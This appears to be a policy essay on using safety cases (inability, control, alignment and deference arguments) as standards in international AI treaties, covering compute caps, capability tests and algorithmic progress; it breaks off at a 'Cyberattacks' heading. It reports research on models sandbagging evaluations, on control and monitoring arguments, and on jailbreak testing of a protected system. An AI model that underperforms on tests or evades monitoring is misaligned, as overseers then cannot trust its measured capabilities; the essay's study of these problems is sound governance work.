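# Inability-based and alignment-based safety arguments as standards in international AI agreements

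## Safety cases, and what a cap and a certificate each claim

An international agreement on advanced AI would be a treaty in which states limit, or set conditions on, building or using the most capable AI systems. No such treaty is in force, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes efforts towards one as still at a very early stage. Researchers have written drafts, however, and anyone drafting such a treaty must decide what counts as showing that a system is safe.

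An agreement can decide which AI systems to allow in two main ways, a cap or certification. A cap forbids systems above a stated level of capability, or of a proxy for capability such as the amount of computation used in training. Certification allows a system once an agreed body accepts evidence that it is safe. A cap makes sense if systems below the line cannot cause a catastrophe, whatever they or their users try, while certifying a powerful system makes sense if it could cause one but reliably would not. Engineers in other industries have spent about sixty years working out how to state and examine claims like these, and they settled on a form called the safety case.

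### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about an object, such as that a model cannot carry out a particular harmful task. Evidence is anything that establishes facts relevant to the claim, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. For example, a model's low score on a biology exam supports the claim that it cannot help build a weapon only if someone explains why a model that fails the exam also could not help a weapon-builder.

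The stated use matters as much as the other parts of a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. The developer has to show that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The case allows for a year's expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and for a limited amount of further training. If improvement exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues also stress that the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise, and that having followed a list of good practices is not such a reason. This default carries over well to treaties.

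Safety cases originated in Britain, and the UK nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Buhl and colleagues tie their rise to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety had meant following product design rules. Critics said those rules did not push firms to think through the safety of the whole system. The method later spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. AI researchers have taken it up in earnest since 2024, including at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Researchers there helped write a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

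Safety cases are widely used, but it is uncertain how well they work. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they make systems safer, though most practitioners think they do, and some critics argue that they create false assurance. They are also hard to apply to AI. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers can list an aircraft control system's hazards in advance because it is built to a specification, while developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice.

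### Why the robber does not steal the diamond

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could use to justify the claim that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. It explains them with the example of a robber and a diamond, in which the robber stands for the AI system and the theft for the catastrophe.

Perhaps the robber is an infant. He cannot walk, so the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it. This is an inability argument: the system lacks the capability to cause the harm, whatever it or its users try to do. To make one, a red team (people whose job is to think like an attacker) lists the ways in which users or the system itself could cause the harm if nothing restrained them. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safer to run and which any system capable of the real thing should be able to do. Developers train the system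 further on worked examples of those tasks, and it still fails. That leaves several things to defend:

- The extra training would have brought the ability out if it were there.
- The system will not acquire the ability later, by learning or because someone modifies it.
- The red team is about as good at finding routes to harm as the real attackers would be.

Clymer and colleagues concede that the last point is hard to show, since no red team finds the best possible supporting software for every task. They propose leaving a margin of safety by showing that the system also fails much easier versions of the task.

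Perhaps the robber could take the diamond if he were free, but he is in jail. This is a control argument, the claim that measures around the system, such as isolation and monitoring, prevent the harm even if the system attempts it. It follows the same steps as an inability argument, but takes those measures into account. The red team assumes that some users and some AI systems will follow the best plan available to them, and tries to show that the plan fails.

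An alignment argument, which Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, claims that a system able to cause a stated harm would reliably not do so. The developer has to show that the system behaved well wherever testers could judge its behaviour, and then that it will continue to behave well in use. The second step is difficult because users will try far more inputs than testers did, and a rare one may set off a disaster. A system might also behave well only because it has not yet had a good opportunity to do otherwise. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought that making this argument conservatively for advanced systems would probably require fundamental advances in research.

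In a deference argument, people rely on a credible AI adviser's judgement that the system is safe, much as regulators rely on human experts. In the diamond example, the head of the security service says the diamond is safe, and there is good reason to believe her.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in the order given as AI systems grow stronger, with inability arguments failing first. They also note that control and alignment arguments, unlike inability arguments, require the developer to have secured the system's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. This difference matters more between states than inside a company. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the monitoring, or retrain it until it no longer behaves as it did. An inability argument can survive the theft, because a model that is too weak to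 do serious harm is too weak wherever it runs, but the safety margin must be wide enough to cover whatever the thief does to the model next.

### What each rule takes for granted

In an inability argument, the premise is that a system lacks a dangerous ability, and the conclusion is that nobody can cause the harm with it. A cap enforces the premise. If the cap is set at the right level and states obey it, every permitted system lacks the ability, and no developer has to prove this model by model.

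The fullest draft of such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants to prevent the building of superintelligent AI until it can be done safely. The draft would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A developer could not exceed the upper limit, however good its evidence of safety.

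A certificate, in the simple version of the mapping, records that an agreed body accepted an alignment argument about one particular system. Here the developer does get to argue its case, and the certificate's value depends on how well the body can judge the argument. The body needs evidence about what a system is inclined to do, as well as what it can do, and evidence about inclinations is scarce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys ways to check compliance, including training models to obey the treaty itself. It concludes that evaluations of the time could not assess a model's propensities and so would not be enough to confirm that the training had worked.

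States that choose a cap still face this difficulty unless the cap is permanent, and most proposals foresee an end. Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for a condition in the agreement that raises the cap once it is met. Some of the candidates he discusses combine a capability threshold with evidence of safety. For example, the cap might rise once someone has built a system that performs above a given level and produces no harmful output under a demanding attack test. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions after, among other things, years of demonstrated success in alignment research and a settled consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. A state that signs a cap with such a condition has agreed to judge alignment evidence later. That may well be sensible, since the evidence should improve in the meantime, but someone still has to write the standard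 for judging it.

### Where the mapping fails

The cap in the Scher draft limits computation rather than capability, and the capability achievable under it can rise over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. They put the open model gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times their limit. If the trend continues, a developer could build its equal within the limit after about a year and a half. After four years, a permitted run could match one that used eighty times as much computation at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same source, one design change, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

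This is why the draft also restricts research into better training methods. Finke likewise argues that the treaty he assumes would not pause AI development by limiting computation, because better data and algorithms would continue to advance it. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, so they set the limit low. The cap is therefore an estimate with a safety margin, which shrinks every year unless the research limits hold or the parties lower the cap.

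Drafters could instead cap capability directly. Finke's examples include forbidding systems that can copy themselves without human help or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. He thinks such a rule might need no relaxation condition, because it would be defined by the danger itself. But no one has yet defined levels of capability in a way that holds up when developers have an interest in getting round the definition. Inspectors would also struggle to check whether a system exceeds a capability cap. They can check a numerical cap more easily, but the number only loosely tracks the danger.

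Control and deference arguments fit neither a cap on capabilities nor a certificate of alignment. A system that is safe only because it is contained may be capable of serious harm, so a strict cap forbids it, and it may intend that harm, so nobody can certify that it is aligned. A treaty could still accept control arguments, but its rules would have to govern the containment: who holds the weights, what the system can reach, and who watches it. Clymer and colleagues give an example of a rule that combines two kinds of argument, under which a system is probably safe if it cannot replicate on its own, or if its weights are secure and its developers monitor its actions well enough. Control and deference are not independent of alignment either. If one AI model monitors another, somebody has to show that the monitor is trustworthy, and relying on an AI adviser requires the same evidence.

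A certifying body could also approve a system on evidence of inability. That would be the natural approach for weak systems, and Buhl and colleagues expect the first AI safety cases to take this form. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a conditional treaty, describes safety cases as one possible basis for deciding whether developers may build a model above a certain threshold. That arrangement combines a cap with a certificate, and the safety case could rest on any kind of evidence.

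Two certificates with the same wording could rest on different arguments. A certificate based on inability should lapse when new software or further training might have given the system the missing skill. One based on alignment should lapse when someone steals the weights, or when people start using the system in conditions unlike those of the tests. A body that writes only "safe" on the certificate will not know what to watch for afterwards, so the treaty should require it to name the argument it accepted.

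### Two harms under one word

"Misuse" can cover two different harms, and the four arguments do not address them equally. People may use a system to do harm, as when a terrorist asks for help with a pathogen, or the system may do harm on its own, pursuing something nobody asked it to. Clymer and colleagues count both, and mixtures of the two, as ways an AI system can cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues distinguish them because they expect humanity could probably survive the first, while the second might cause extinction.

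An inability argument covers both misuse by users and harm the system initiates itself. The red team lists the strategies that users or the system might pursue, and if the system is too weak to carry out any of them, it does not matter who intended the harm.

How much an alignment argument covers depends on what the system is aligned to. Clymer and colleagues say a developer might, for example, try to establish that a system acts on the preferences of a particular person or group. If that person wants a pathogen, alignment makes the system dangerous. An alignment argument therefore covers harmful users only if the system also reliably refuses them, even when they try to trick it. Clymer and colleagues treat resistance to such tricks, known as jailbreaks, as part of trustworthiness, but it needs its own evidence, which has been mixed. Finke describes a test published in 2025 in which testers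 attacked a protected system for about 3,000 hours, and none found a way to get harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

A model's refusals do not stop a government that holds its weights, because that government can retrain it or have the developer rewrite the rules the model follows. A certificate that a model obeys its developer gives little reassurance to a government that fears the developer's own state.

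A cap has an initial advantage because governments with different fears can agree on the same number. Scher and colleagues observe that people who do not worry about AI acting on its own may still support a halt because it also limits misuse and other dangers. This advantage ends when governments want to raise the cap because, as Finke notes, they then have to agree on why they wanted it.

Anyone writing or judging such a standard faces three questions. Which of the four arguments can drafters turn into a rule that an inspector could apply? How capable must systems become before nobody can honestly argue inability? Which arguments would a rival state accept when the evidence comes from a developer it does not trust and concerns a system it may never be allowed to examine freely?

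## Writing a rule that rests on inability

Of the four arguments, inability is the easiest to turn into a rule. Developers already rely on it, usually implicitly, whenever they release a model because it scored low on tests of dangerous skills. The most useful pattern for a drafter is *Safety case template for frontier AI* by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), who worked with the UK AI Security Institute. The paper sets out, claim by claim, how a developer could argue that a model does not add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattack.

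The template starts with that broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until test results can settle them. Each time, someone has to assume that the narrower claims together establish the broader one. The developer defends those assumptions in a safety case, but the parties to a treaty have to decide who makes them.

### From a harm to its routes

Goemans and colleagues choose not to put a number on "unacceptable". Nobody can yet measure such risks reliably, and they think a figure would suggest more rigour than the tests can support. They also assume that someone else has already weighed the system's benefits and decided how much risk to accept. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a shorter account of the same work, also sets no thresholds and refers to an agreement among governments in Seoul to develop them together. In a treaty, the signatories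 have to decide how much risk is acceptable. If they leave "unacceptable" undefined, each developer will define it for itself.

Whether an AI model can enable a harm also depends on who uses it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, compares the harm to a gate that an actor reaches by climbing a ladder. The rungs are things like money, expertise, materials and access, and a model adds some of them. A model that explains uranium enrichment does not give a novice any centrifuges, but a state that already has centrifuges may need only the explanation. The same model can therefore meet an inability standard for one actor and fail it for another.

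The template from Goemans and colleagues describes each route to harm, which they call a risk model, as a combination of attacker, method and target. Their main example is a technical non-expert who uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Buhl and colleagues sketch a simpler version, which breaks the safety claim into "red lines", abilities that the system must not have. Red lines make a treaty shorter, but they leave out the reasoning that connects each ability to the harm, which the parties will need when they argue about moving a line.

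Nobody can test every route to an attack, so Goemans and colleagues suggest testing those that require the least skill. If a system cannot help with a basic attack, it is unlikely to help with a harder one. This saves a lot of work, but it can fail when a treaty has to cover states as well as criminals. According to CSIS, researchers in 2026 used specially trained models to write thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made and tested nearly 300 of them, of which 16 worked. The project needed expert staff and a well-equipped laboratory, so those models would barely help a novice, and a rule that tested only whether models help novices would permit them. The list of routes should include at least one attacker who already has most of the necessary skills and equipment.

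The template offers no test for attacks that use methods nobody has thought of yet. It relies on the developer to watch for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case when one appears and take the system offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues raise serious objections, which they call defeaters, to this part of their template. They note that harm may arrive faster than anyone can respond, and that developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw it at all. A treaty that borrows this part of the template should give an outside body the power to order a withdrawal and should set stricter requirements for models with open weights.

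### Tasks and pass marks

The template uses capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks for each route. In these exercises, the system has to find a hidden string of characters in a computer set up for the purpose. A program can grade each attempt by checking whether the system found the string. One set of exercises covers finding weaknesses in software and another covers exploiting them.

Developers can use expert opinion or experiments to argue that these exercises are good proxies for the real attack. But whoever picks the exercises may be tempted to pick ones the system does badly on, because a low score allows the release. Separate scores for the two skills can also understate the ability of a system that is good at combining them. These problems suggest that the inspecting body should choose the exercises, and that some should run all the way from finding a weakness to using it.

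Testers base the pass mark on how well different kinds of attacker do without the system, using only an internet search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices solve 10% of the exercises and cybersecurity apprentices solve 40%. If novices using the system reach 40%, the system has raised them to the level of apprentices, so it fails. The baselines are uncertain because study volunteers don't have the motives or practical constraints of real attackers.

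Goemans and colleagues admit that their template treats each claim as simply true or false, and they suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in future versions. In practice every claim is a little uncertain, and the overall uncertainty grows with each claim added. If a case rests on five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is about 77%. A treaty body could start more modestly by asking developers which claim they are least sure of.

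### What a run of failures proves

Suppose the system fails every time. If its true chance of success on each try is *p*, and the tries are independent, then the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large *p* could be before such a run became implausible, and they usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives the upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

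After ten failures in ten tries, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about 26%. It falls to 4.9% after 60 tries with no successes and to 1% after 300. For larger runs with no successes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as many tries. A single success in 300 tries raises the bound to about 1.6%.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance each has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A 1% bound gives little assurance against a cyberattack, where a failed attempt may cost a few dollars and go unnoticed. It gives more assurance where each attempt uses up scarce materials.

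A rule that covers several routes requires more testing of each one. If a treaty lists 20 routes and testers check each at the 95% confidence level, the chance of at least one false reassurance can be as high as 64%. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1% on all 20 routes, testers need about 600 consecutive failures on each route instead of 300.

All of this assumes that tries are independent, and they seldom are. Testers run the same model, often with the same instructions and tools, on a limited set of exercises. If confusing instructions cause all 300 failures, those failures provide little more evidence than one would. In a milder case, testers might run 30 exercises ten times each with a model that either always solves a given exercise or never does. They then have only 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5%.

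The tries are also unrepresentative of real attacks, because testers choose exercises they can build and grade, while an attacker looks for the target the system handles best. The formula bounds the success rate only on exercises like those in the test, run in the same way. It does not estimate how much better the system might do with a better set-up.

### When a low score hides ability

A model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Goemans and colleagues match the effort to the attacker. Light effort may be enough for a route that involves a novice, but one that involves skilled attackers calls for the best available elicitation. That means trying many prompts, giving the model tools such as a web browser, building software that lets it work through several steps, and training it further on examples of the task. Testers continue until more effort brings little improvement.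 Even then, a state may have better training data than the testers, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities.

A treaty would change developers' incentives when they test their models. Developers currently compete on benchmark scores, so they try to get the best performance they can. If a high score meant a ban, they would benefit from testing less thoroughly. The rule should therefore require independent testers, or at least set a minimum effort in expert hours, tools and further training of the model. Goemans and colleagues also propose that outsiders review the record of each test.

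The system may also sandbag, meaning that it performs below its real ability on a test. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could do this deliberately. But Taylor, Black and colleagues point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that frontier models can already imitate weaker ones and sometimes behave differently when they are being tested.

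Taylor and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic, ran a contest to see whether testers could detect models trained to underperform on certain tests. One team prepared five models, some of them trained this way, and the other team had to work out which ones. After 160 hours without being allowed to train the models, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train them, it got two right.

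Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full ability of every sandbagging model in the study, but training on different tasks did not. The method was still a poor way to detect sandbagging because it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back.

That flaw matters much less for an inability rule, though, because the rule has to establish what the system could do in the wrong hands. If a single example raises the system's score, an attacker who can retrain it could do the same. A drafter could require testers to train the system on worked examples of the tested task before they score it. They can't usefully write "the system must not sandbag", because no inspector could check it.

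This evidence is limited. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models across a practice round and the final, all of their sandbagging models came from one base model, and they offer no statistical guarantees. They warn that underperformance trained into a model may be easier to undo than underperformance a model arrives at by its own reasoning. But a treaty must guard against developers who deliberately train models to fail inspections, and the contest represents that case well.

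Work from 2026 has not changed the situation much. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes methods for detecting sandbagging as underdeveloped, and notes that most of them try to recover hidden ability instead of spotting the underperformance. *Propensities Please* (2026) says the basic difficulty is that sandbagging is a gap between a score and a true ability that may be unknown.

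Finally, even an honest and thorough test can go out of date. People find better prompts, build better tools and train the model further, all of which takes few resources compared with making the model. Further training typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists one estimate that a single improvement of this kind usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would.

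The margin has to be wide enough to cover all of this. Goemans and colleagues propose setting the pass mark conservatively, so that a moderate improvement after release does not make the system dangerous. With the invented numbers above, the inspecting body might fail a system once novices using it reach 25%, well below the apprentices' 40%. The AI Security Institute adds that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because small doubts about the exercises or the baselines then begin to matter.

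A clause for this one route might read: "A developer may release the system if independent testers, after training it on worked examples and equipping it with the best available tools, find that novices using it solve no more than 25% of the exercises set by the inspecting body. The permission lapses after six months, or sooner if anyone finds a method that substantially raises the score." The numbers are placeholders, and each of the other terms guards against a specific way a low score can mislead.

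### Counting computation instead

That clause takes a lot of expert judgement to apply, and it applies only after someone has trained the system. Many drafters therefore prefer to limit training computation. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and an inspector can compare it with the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that such limits are objective and allow governments to act before dangerous abilities emerge.

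Drafters disagree on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a limit. The strict limits are 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two proposals, 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, so the highest is a thousand times the lowest. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, that gap equals about six years of algorithmic progress.

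The same improvement weakens any fixed limit. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a run at the limit is equivalent to one *r*ᵗ times as large at the start. After two years, a fixed cap allows 9 times the effective computation if *r* is 3, and 36 times if *r* is 6. To hold effective computation constant over those two years, a cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ in the first case and 2.8 × 10²² in the second.

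A fixed cap on training computation still slows progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computation used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, effective computation grows 15-fold a year, or about 3.9 doublings. A cap removes the 2.3 doublings that come from bigger runs and leaves the 1.6 that come from algorithms, so progress by this measure continues at about 40% of its earlier pace. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, it continues at nearly 60%.

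### How fast a cap wears out

The result therefore depends on *r*, and researchers' estimates of it differ by more than a factor of ten. The familiar figure of 3 times a year comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The paper compared 231 language models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months, which is equivalent to 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. It covered only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training.

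*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate for algorithmic progress of a factor of 6 a year. To separate better algorithms from bigger training runs, the paper had to estimate how much ability extra computation adds, using three generations of Meta's Llama models. The results differed so much between generations that the estimates of algorithmic progress ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50 a year.

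MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. For each level of ability, it takes the models that had reached that level with the least computation so far and measures how quickly the requirement fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. The paper forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also wrote the strictest of the treaty drafts, and fast progress strengthens its case for a low limit, though anyone can check the method. The method's main weakness is that only a handful of models define each trend line. Epoch AI notes that this approach has produced one figure of 30,000 times a year.

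The same review estimates the rate at about 10 times a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Its author, who also led the work on the 6-times estimate, calls the evidence shoddy and says his guess could change from one day to the next.

Two other figures have a narrower scope. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a rate of about 3 times a year from the falling price of running open models, which reflects the cost of using a model more than the cost of training it. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only 1.6 times a year when the training data and model size stay the same.

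| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Effective computation under a fixed cap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms alone, at fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | Pretraining | 3 times | 9 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, across many benchmarks | 6 times | 36 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 review | All stages of training | 10 times | 100 times |
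| MIRI | Catching up with abilities that already exist | 20 times | 400 times |

Multiplying a low cap by the overall rate of algorithmic progress may overstate how much effective computation it would allow over time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main inventions of the past decade in small training runs. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The rest seems to come largely from inventions that help more as training runs grow, such as the transformer. A cap that keeps runs small would prevent developers from getting much of that gain. Epoch AI calculates from their results that algorithms improved by about 2.2 times a year for runs of 10²³ operations. At that rate, a fixed cap would allow about 5 times the effective computation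 after two years.

I would not base a treaty on that figure, because the researchers trained no model with more than 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated the remaining five orders of magnitude. They also did not measure gains from better data or from later stages of training. Past experience comes from a period when the leading developers had little reason to optimise small runs. A long-lasting limit would give them one, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) predicts that they might then get steadily better at small runs, as university laboratories already do.

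A limit on computation is also unlikely to stop people inventing better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past algorithmic inventions and checks how many would have been possible under various compute caps. It concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

AI systems may also speed up research into better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could accelerate itself with no growth in computation or human staff. It did so in 49% of the simulations. The share was zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. The model does not account for a shortage of training computation holding back progress, and a cap would create that shortage. Still, a treaty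 should not assume that *r* stays constant.

The usual remedy is to lower the cap over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise it. The paper cites the EU as a precedent, since the Commission can update its threshold without full parliamentary approval. To keep the drift below a doubling, the panel would need to act about every eight months if algorithms improve threefold a year, and every three and a half months if they improve tenfold. Parties rarely revise treaties that quickly. It would be safer for the cap to fall automatically on a published schedule unless the parties agree to hold it, because it would then keep falling during a deadlock.

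A lower cap is harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) points out that as dangerous models take less computation to train, developers can train them on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough, and counting computation would no longer work.

### Ability that the count misses

Even a well-chosen cap on training computation leaves out some of the computation that makes a system capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing rules based on training computation and finds that none places obligations on inference, the computation used to run a finished model. A model can do more without further training if it reasons for longer, or if it produces many answers and keeps the best. Barnett thinks this may be manageable if dangerous amounts of inference need large clusters, because a treaty would already monitor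 those clusters.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another gap in rules that count training computation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training computation. The count usually includes only the small model's training. A treaty therefore has to specify whether the larger model's computation counts too, and what happens when that model belongs to someone else.

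Limits on further training have a similar weakness. The strictest draft allows at most 10²³ operations of additional training on an existing model. But if further training typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, it would typically take less than 10²² operations for a model trained at that draft's limit of 10²⁴. The limit would therefore allow most ordinary further training, though it would rule out very large efforts.

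### Other yardsticks

A rule could cap ability directly by setting a maximum time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software and research tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Diplomats can easily understand this number, and it stays valid as algorithms improve because it reflects what the system can do. But Tadepalli reports that the horizon of the leading models has doubled every four to seven months, so a safety margin of one doubling lasts about that long.

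The 50% standard also misses rare successes. A system that completes a longer and more dangerous task only 5% of the time falls far short of the standard, but it has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent tries. A horizon measured on software tasks gives no direct evidence about a system's abilities in biology.

A benchmark index covers more ground. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

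score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the ability of the model, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. When ability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The index tracks METR's time horizons closely, explaining about 85% of the variation in their logarithm. The scale has no natural units, however, and numbers from different versions are hard to compare, so a treaty would have to freeze one version.

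A cap on a single overall score also ignores differences between skills. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A cap of 165 on the overall index would have banned Astra and allowed Fable 5.1, even though software engineering ability probably matters more for cyberattacks. Ho and colleagues add that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that scores depend on the tools and the amount of inference that testers allow. A developer who wanted to stay under the cap could limit both.

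Uplift trials come closest to measuring the harm itself. Researchers give one group the AI system, give another group only the internet, and compare how well they do on a dangerous task or a safe equivalent. CSIS reports that in one study non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about 34% of the AI group did, which is 3.4 times the success rate rather than 4.7. In a separate trial, 153 participants did the laboratory work, and the researchers found no significant effect on whether people completed several stages of it. A treaty would therefore have treated these models as dangerous if it counted written protocols, but not if it counted laboratory results.

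The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and was small enough to miss a modest effect. Uplift trials are also slow and expensive, and they show only what their participants could do, so a trial with novices leaves out experts, states and systems that act on their own. A rule can use training computation, which is known in advance, to decide which systems must be tested, as long as it also covers distilled models and those that run with heavy inference. Task tests can then clear the systems that fall far below the pass mark, leaving uplift trials for those near it.

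## Judging when inability can no longer be shown

An inability argument fails once testers can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. Developers' records from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this usually happens before anyone shows that the ability exists. OpenAI reached that point for help with biological weapons in 2025 and for serious cyberattacks in February 2026. Researchers disagree about whether Anthropic has reached it for speeding up AI research. The argument still holds for designing new biological weapons, but by a smaller margin than before.

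### Ruled out, not ruled out, demonstrated

Tests for a dangerous ability can rule it out, fail to rule it out, or demonstrate it. Suppose a harm becomes possible at ability *T*, testers measure a system's ability as *M*, and its real ability could be up to *h* times *M*. The hidden-ability factor *h* allows for weak elicitation and sandbagging.

- Testers have ruled the ability out if *M* × *h* is below *T*.
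- They have demonstrated it if *M* is at or above *T*.
- Otherwise they have not ruled it out.

Suppose *T* is a task that takes a skilled person 40 hours and *h* is 2. Testers can clear a system that manages 10-hour tasks but not one that manages 25-hour tasks. The second system might be able to manage 50-hour tasks, even though nobody has seen it complete a 40-hour one.

An inconclusive capability test does not support an inability argument. Buhl and colleagues recommend that reviewers assume a system is unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. A reviewer who does so has to reject the argument, even if nobody has seen the system display a dangerous capability.

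One objection is that testers can never rule out an ability completely, so a strict reader would have rejected inability arguments for even the weakest chatbots. The parties can avoid this by agreeing in advance on a confidence level and a value for *h*. A calculation then determines whether testers have ruled an ability out, though people will still argue about *h*.

A more serious objection is that some systems that testers can't clear will turn out to be harmless. Under certification, the developer of such a system can still offer a different argument, such as one that relies on containment, but under a cap on capability it can't, so a false alarm means losing the whole system.

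Developers have no common practice. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and for a model that reaches Critical it also requires safeguards during development. These rules refer to models that reach a level, but OpenAI has also applied them to models that it could not show were below one. Anthropic has been less willing to do this for AI research abilities. The table gives the position in November 2026.

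| Ability | Last cleared | No longer cleared | Demonstrated | Inability argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cyberattacks (OpenAI's High) | GPT-5.2-Codex | 5 February 2026 | By August 2026 | Lapsed |
| Attacks on hardened systems without human help (OpenAI's Critical) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Lapsed |
| Meaningful help for novices with biological weapons (OpenAI's High) | Models before mid-2025 | 2025 | November 2026, according to OpenAI | Lapsed |
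| New biological or chemical weapons (Anthropic's CB-2) | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not yet | Not yet | Holds narrowly |
| Doubling the pace of AI research (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic | July 2026 is plausible, according to METR | Not yet | Disputed |
| AI self-improvement (OpenAI's High) | GPT-6.2 Sol | By November 2026 | November 2026, for GPT-6.2 Astra | Lapsed for the strongest model |
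| Research projects lasting several weeks | Claude Mythos 5 | Not yet | Not yet | Holds, but the tests are running out |

### Cyberattacks

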